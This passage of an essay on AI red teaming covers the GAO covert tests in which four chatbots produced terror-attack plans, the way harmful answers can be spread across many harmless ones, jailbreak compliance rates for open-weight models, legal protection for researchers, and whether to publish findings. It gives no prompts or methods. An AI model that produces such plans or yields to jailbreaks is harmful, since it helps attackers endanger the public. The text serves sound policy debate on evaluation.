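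GAO also agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance and that nobody should use them to compare the products. With one trial per product, a success is compatible at 95% confidence with a success rate as low as 5%. Four successes in four trials are stronger evidence about the group, because if all four products had the same success rate, it would probably be at least 47% (0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47).

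According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, one company told GAO that about a third of more than 300 prompts got harmless answers, a third got refusals and a third got safer alternatives. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and found that three, less than 1%, fell short of its policies. But an attacker needs only a few bad answers and can combine them with harmless ones, so grading each answer on its own will miss a plan spread over hundreds of them.

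Covert tests are good at showing what a real user would encounter. UK AISI worked with account bans switched off, so it could only infer that OpenAI would have caught a real attacker. GAO tested covertly and could see how the companies responded. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the investigators could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it treats paid American accounts like GAO's as lower risk than free or foreign ones, which would presumably also apply to a domestic attacker who paid for an account.

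These bodies are much worse at getting flaws repaired. The companies wrote to GAO in October, months after the tests, and Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards (Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*). All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI reran the requests on GPT-6 Astra, which refused those that had led to the company's three bad answers, but nobody outside OpenAI checked this. GAO could repeat the test next year. It would learn more if it gave every product both scenarios, repeated each trial and had another group use only a search engine.

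### Models that anyone can download

Testers don't need a developer's help to study a model whose weights are public. They can run it on their own computers, inspect its internals, train it further and remove its safeguards without the developer knowing. Governments can therefore test foreign models whose developers would never sign an agreement. CAISI and UK AISI assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. An earlier CAISI evaluation, from September 2025, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

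OpenAI could fix the problems that UK AISI reported, but a developer cannot repair copies of a model that people downloaded before the tester had a result. Testers can still use the finding to warn companies against building on the model and to tell defenders what to prepare for.

### Permission to test

GAO is an arm of Congress, and its investigators had little to fear from the companies. A university researcher who did the same thing might be sued under computer misuse laws, and could lose their account because developers' terms of service usually forbid attempts to get past safeguards. The threat alone may deter researchers, particularly those without a legal department.

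*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly, or suspend their accounts. Because a company can't easily distinguish a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one, the proposal would let independent bodies such as universities vet researchers in advance. Bug bounties already give similar permission, but the company decides which flaws are in scope and may exclude those that embarrass it.

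A developer's promise does not bind prosecutors. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy helps people who look for security holes, but it less clearly covers someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. A future administration could also withdraw it.

Child abuse imagery is the hardest case. In Britain it is a crime to make or possess such an image, even with good intentions, so a red teamer whose test succeeds may have committed an offence. Even developers have therefore had to avoid testing for it directly. In February 2025 UK AISI announced a team that would work with the Home Office on this and other crimes, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*, but a government team also needs a clear legal basis for such tests.

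In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill under which ministers could authorise named testers, including developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to check whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. It also promised a group of experts to work out how to keep any illegal images secure and protect the testers' wellbeing. Limiting the work to named testers suits this subject, since very few people need to do it and the material must not spread. The same limit would suit red teaming in general poorly, because much of the value there comes from strangers trying things that nobody had thought of.

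### Publishing or withholding results

Publishing a finding lets other developers look for the same flaw, lets outsiders check the test, and gives the company a reason to fix the flaw quickly. It can also teach attackers how to exploit it. Kevin Walsh, who directed GAO's work, told Cybernews there was "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release its report (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*). Walsh thought staying silent would be like putting one's head in the sand.

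GAO compromised by publishing the design, results and limits, while withholding the prompts, the methods and which product gave which answers. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for reports of outside evaluations to disclose more, including how the testers brought out the model's abilities, what tools and resources they had and how they checked their results. That much disclosure is right for most capability evaluations, but the method for a bypass that still works should go only to the developer until the repair has passed a retest. Whether to name the products is harder to decide. GAO was right that four single trials could not support a ranking, but customers would have a fair claim to the names after a larger test.

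Political embarrassment is a bad reason to withhold findings, but it seems to have kept at least one study from being published. At the CAMLIS exercise of October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several systems, including Meta's downloadable Llama model. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that NIST, the government partner, never released the finished study. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden too. CAISI's later halt to its safety reports fits the same pattern.

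Trade secrets are a better reason, but they only justify keeping evidence from competitors. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's November report on how fast the company's research was speeding up. Anthropic declined because the redacted parts could help other developers go faster. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter of 4 December, Byrne (2026) accepted that this was a case against publication and asked to receive the report in confidence by 11 December. The company has already shown the material to METR, so it is hard to see why a committee that could keep it secure should not read it. MPs would still need someone to explain it to them, and UK AISI has the staff to do that.
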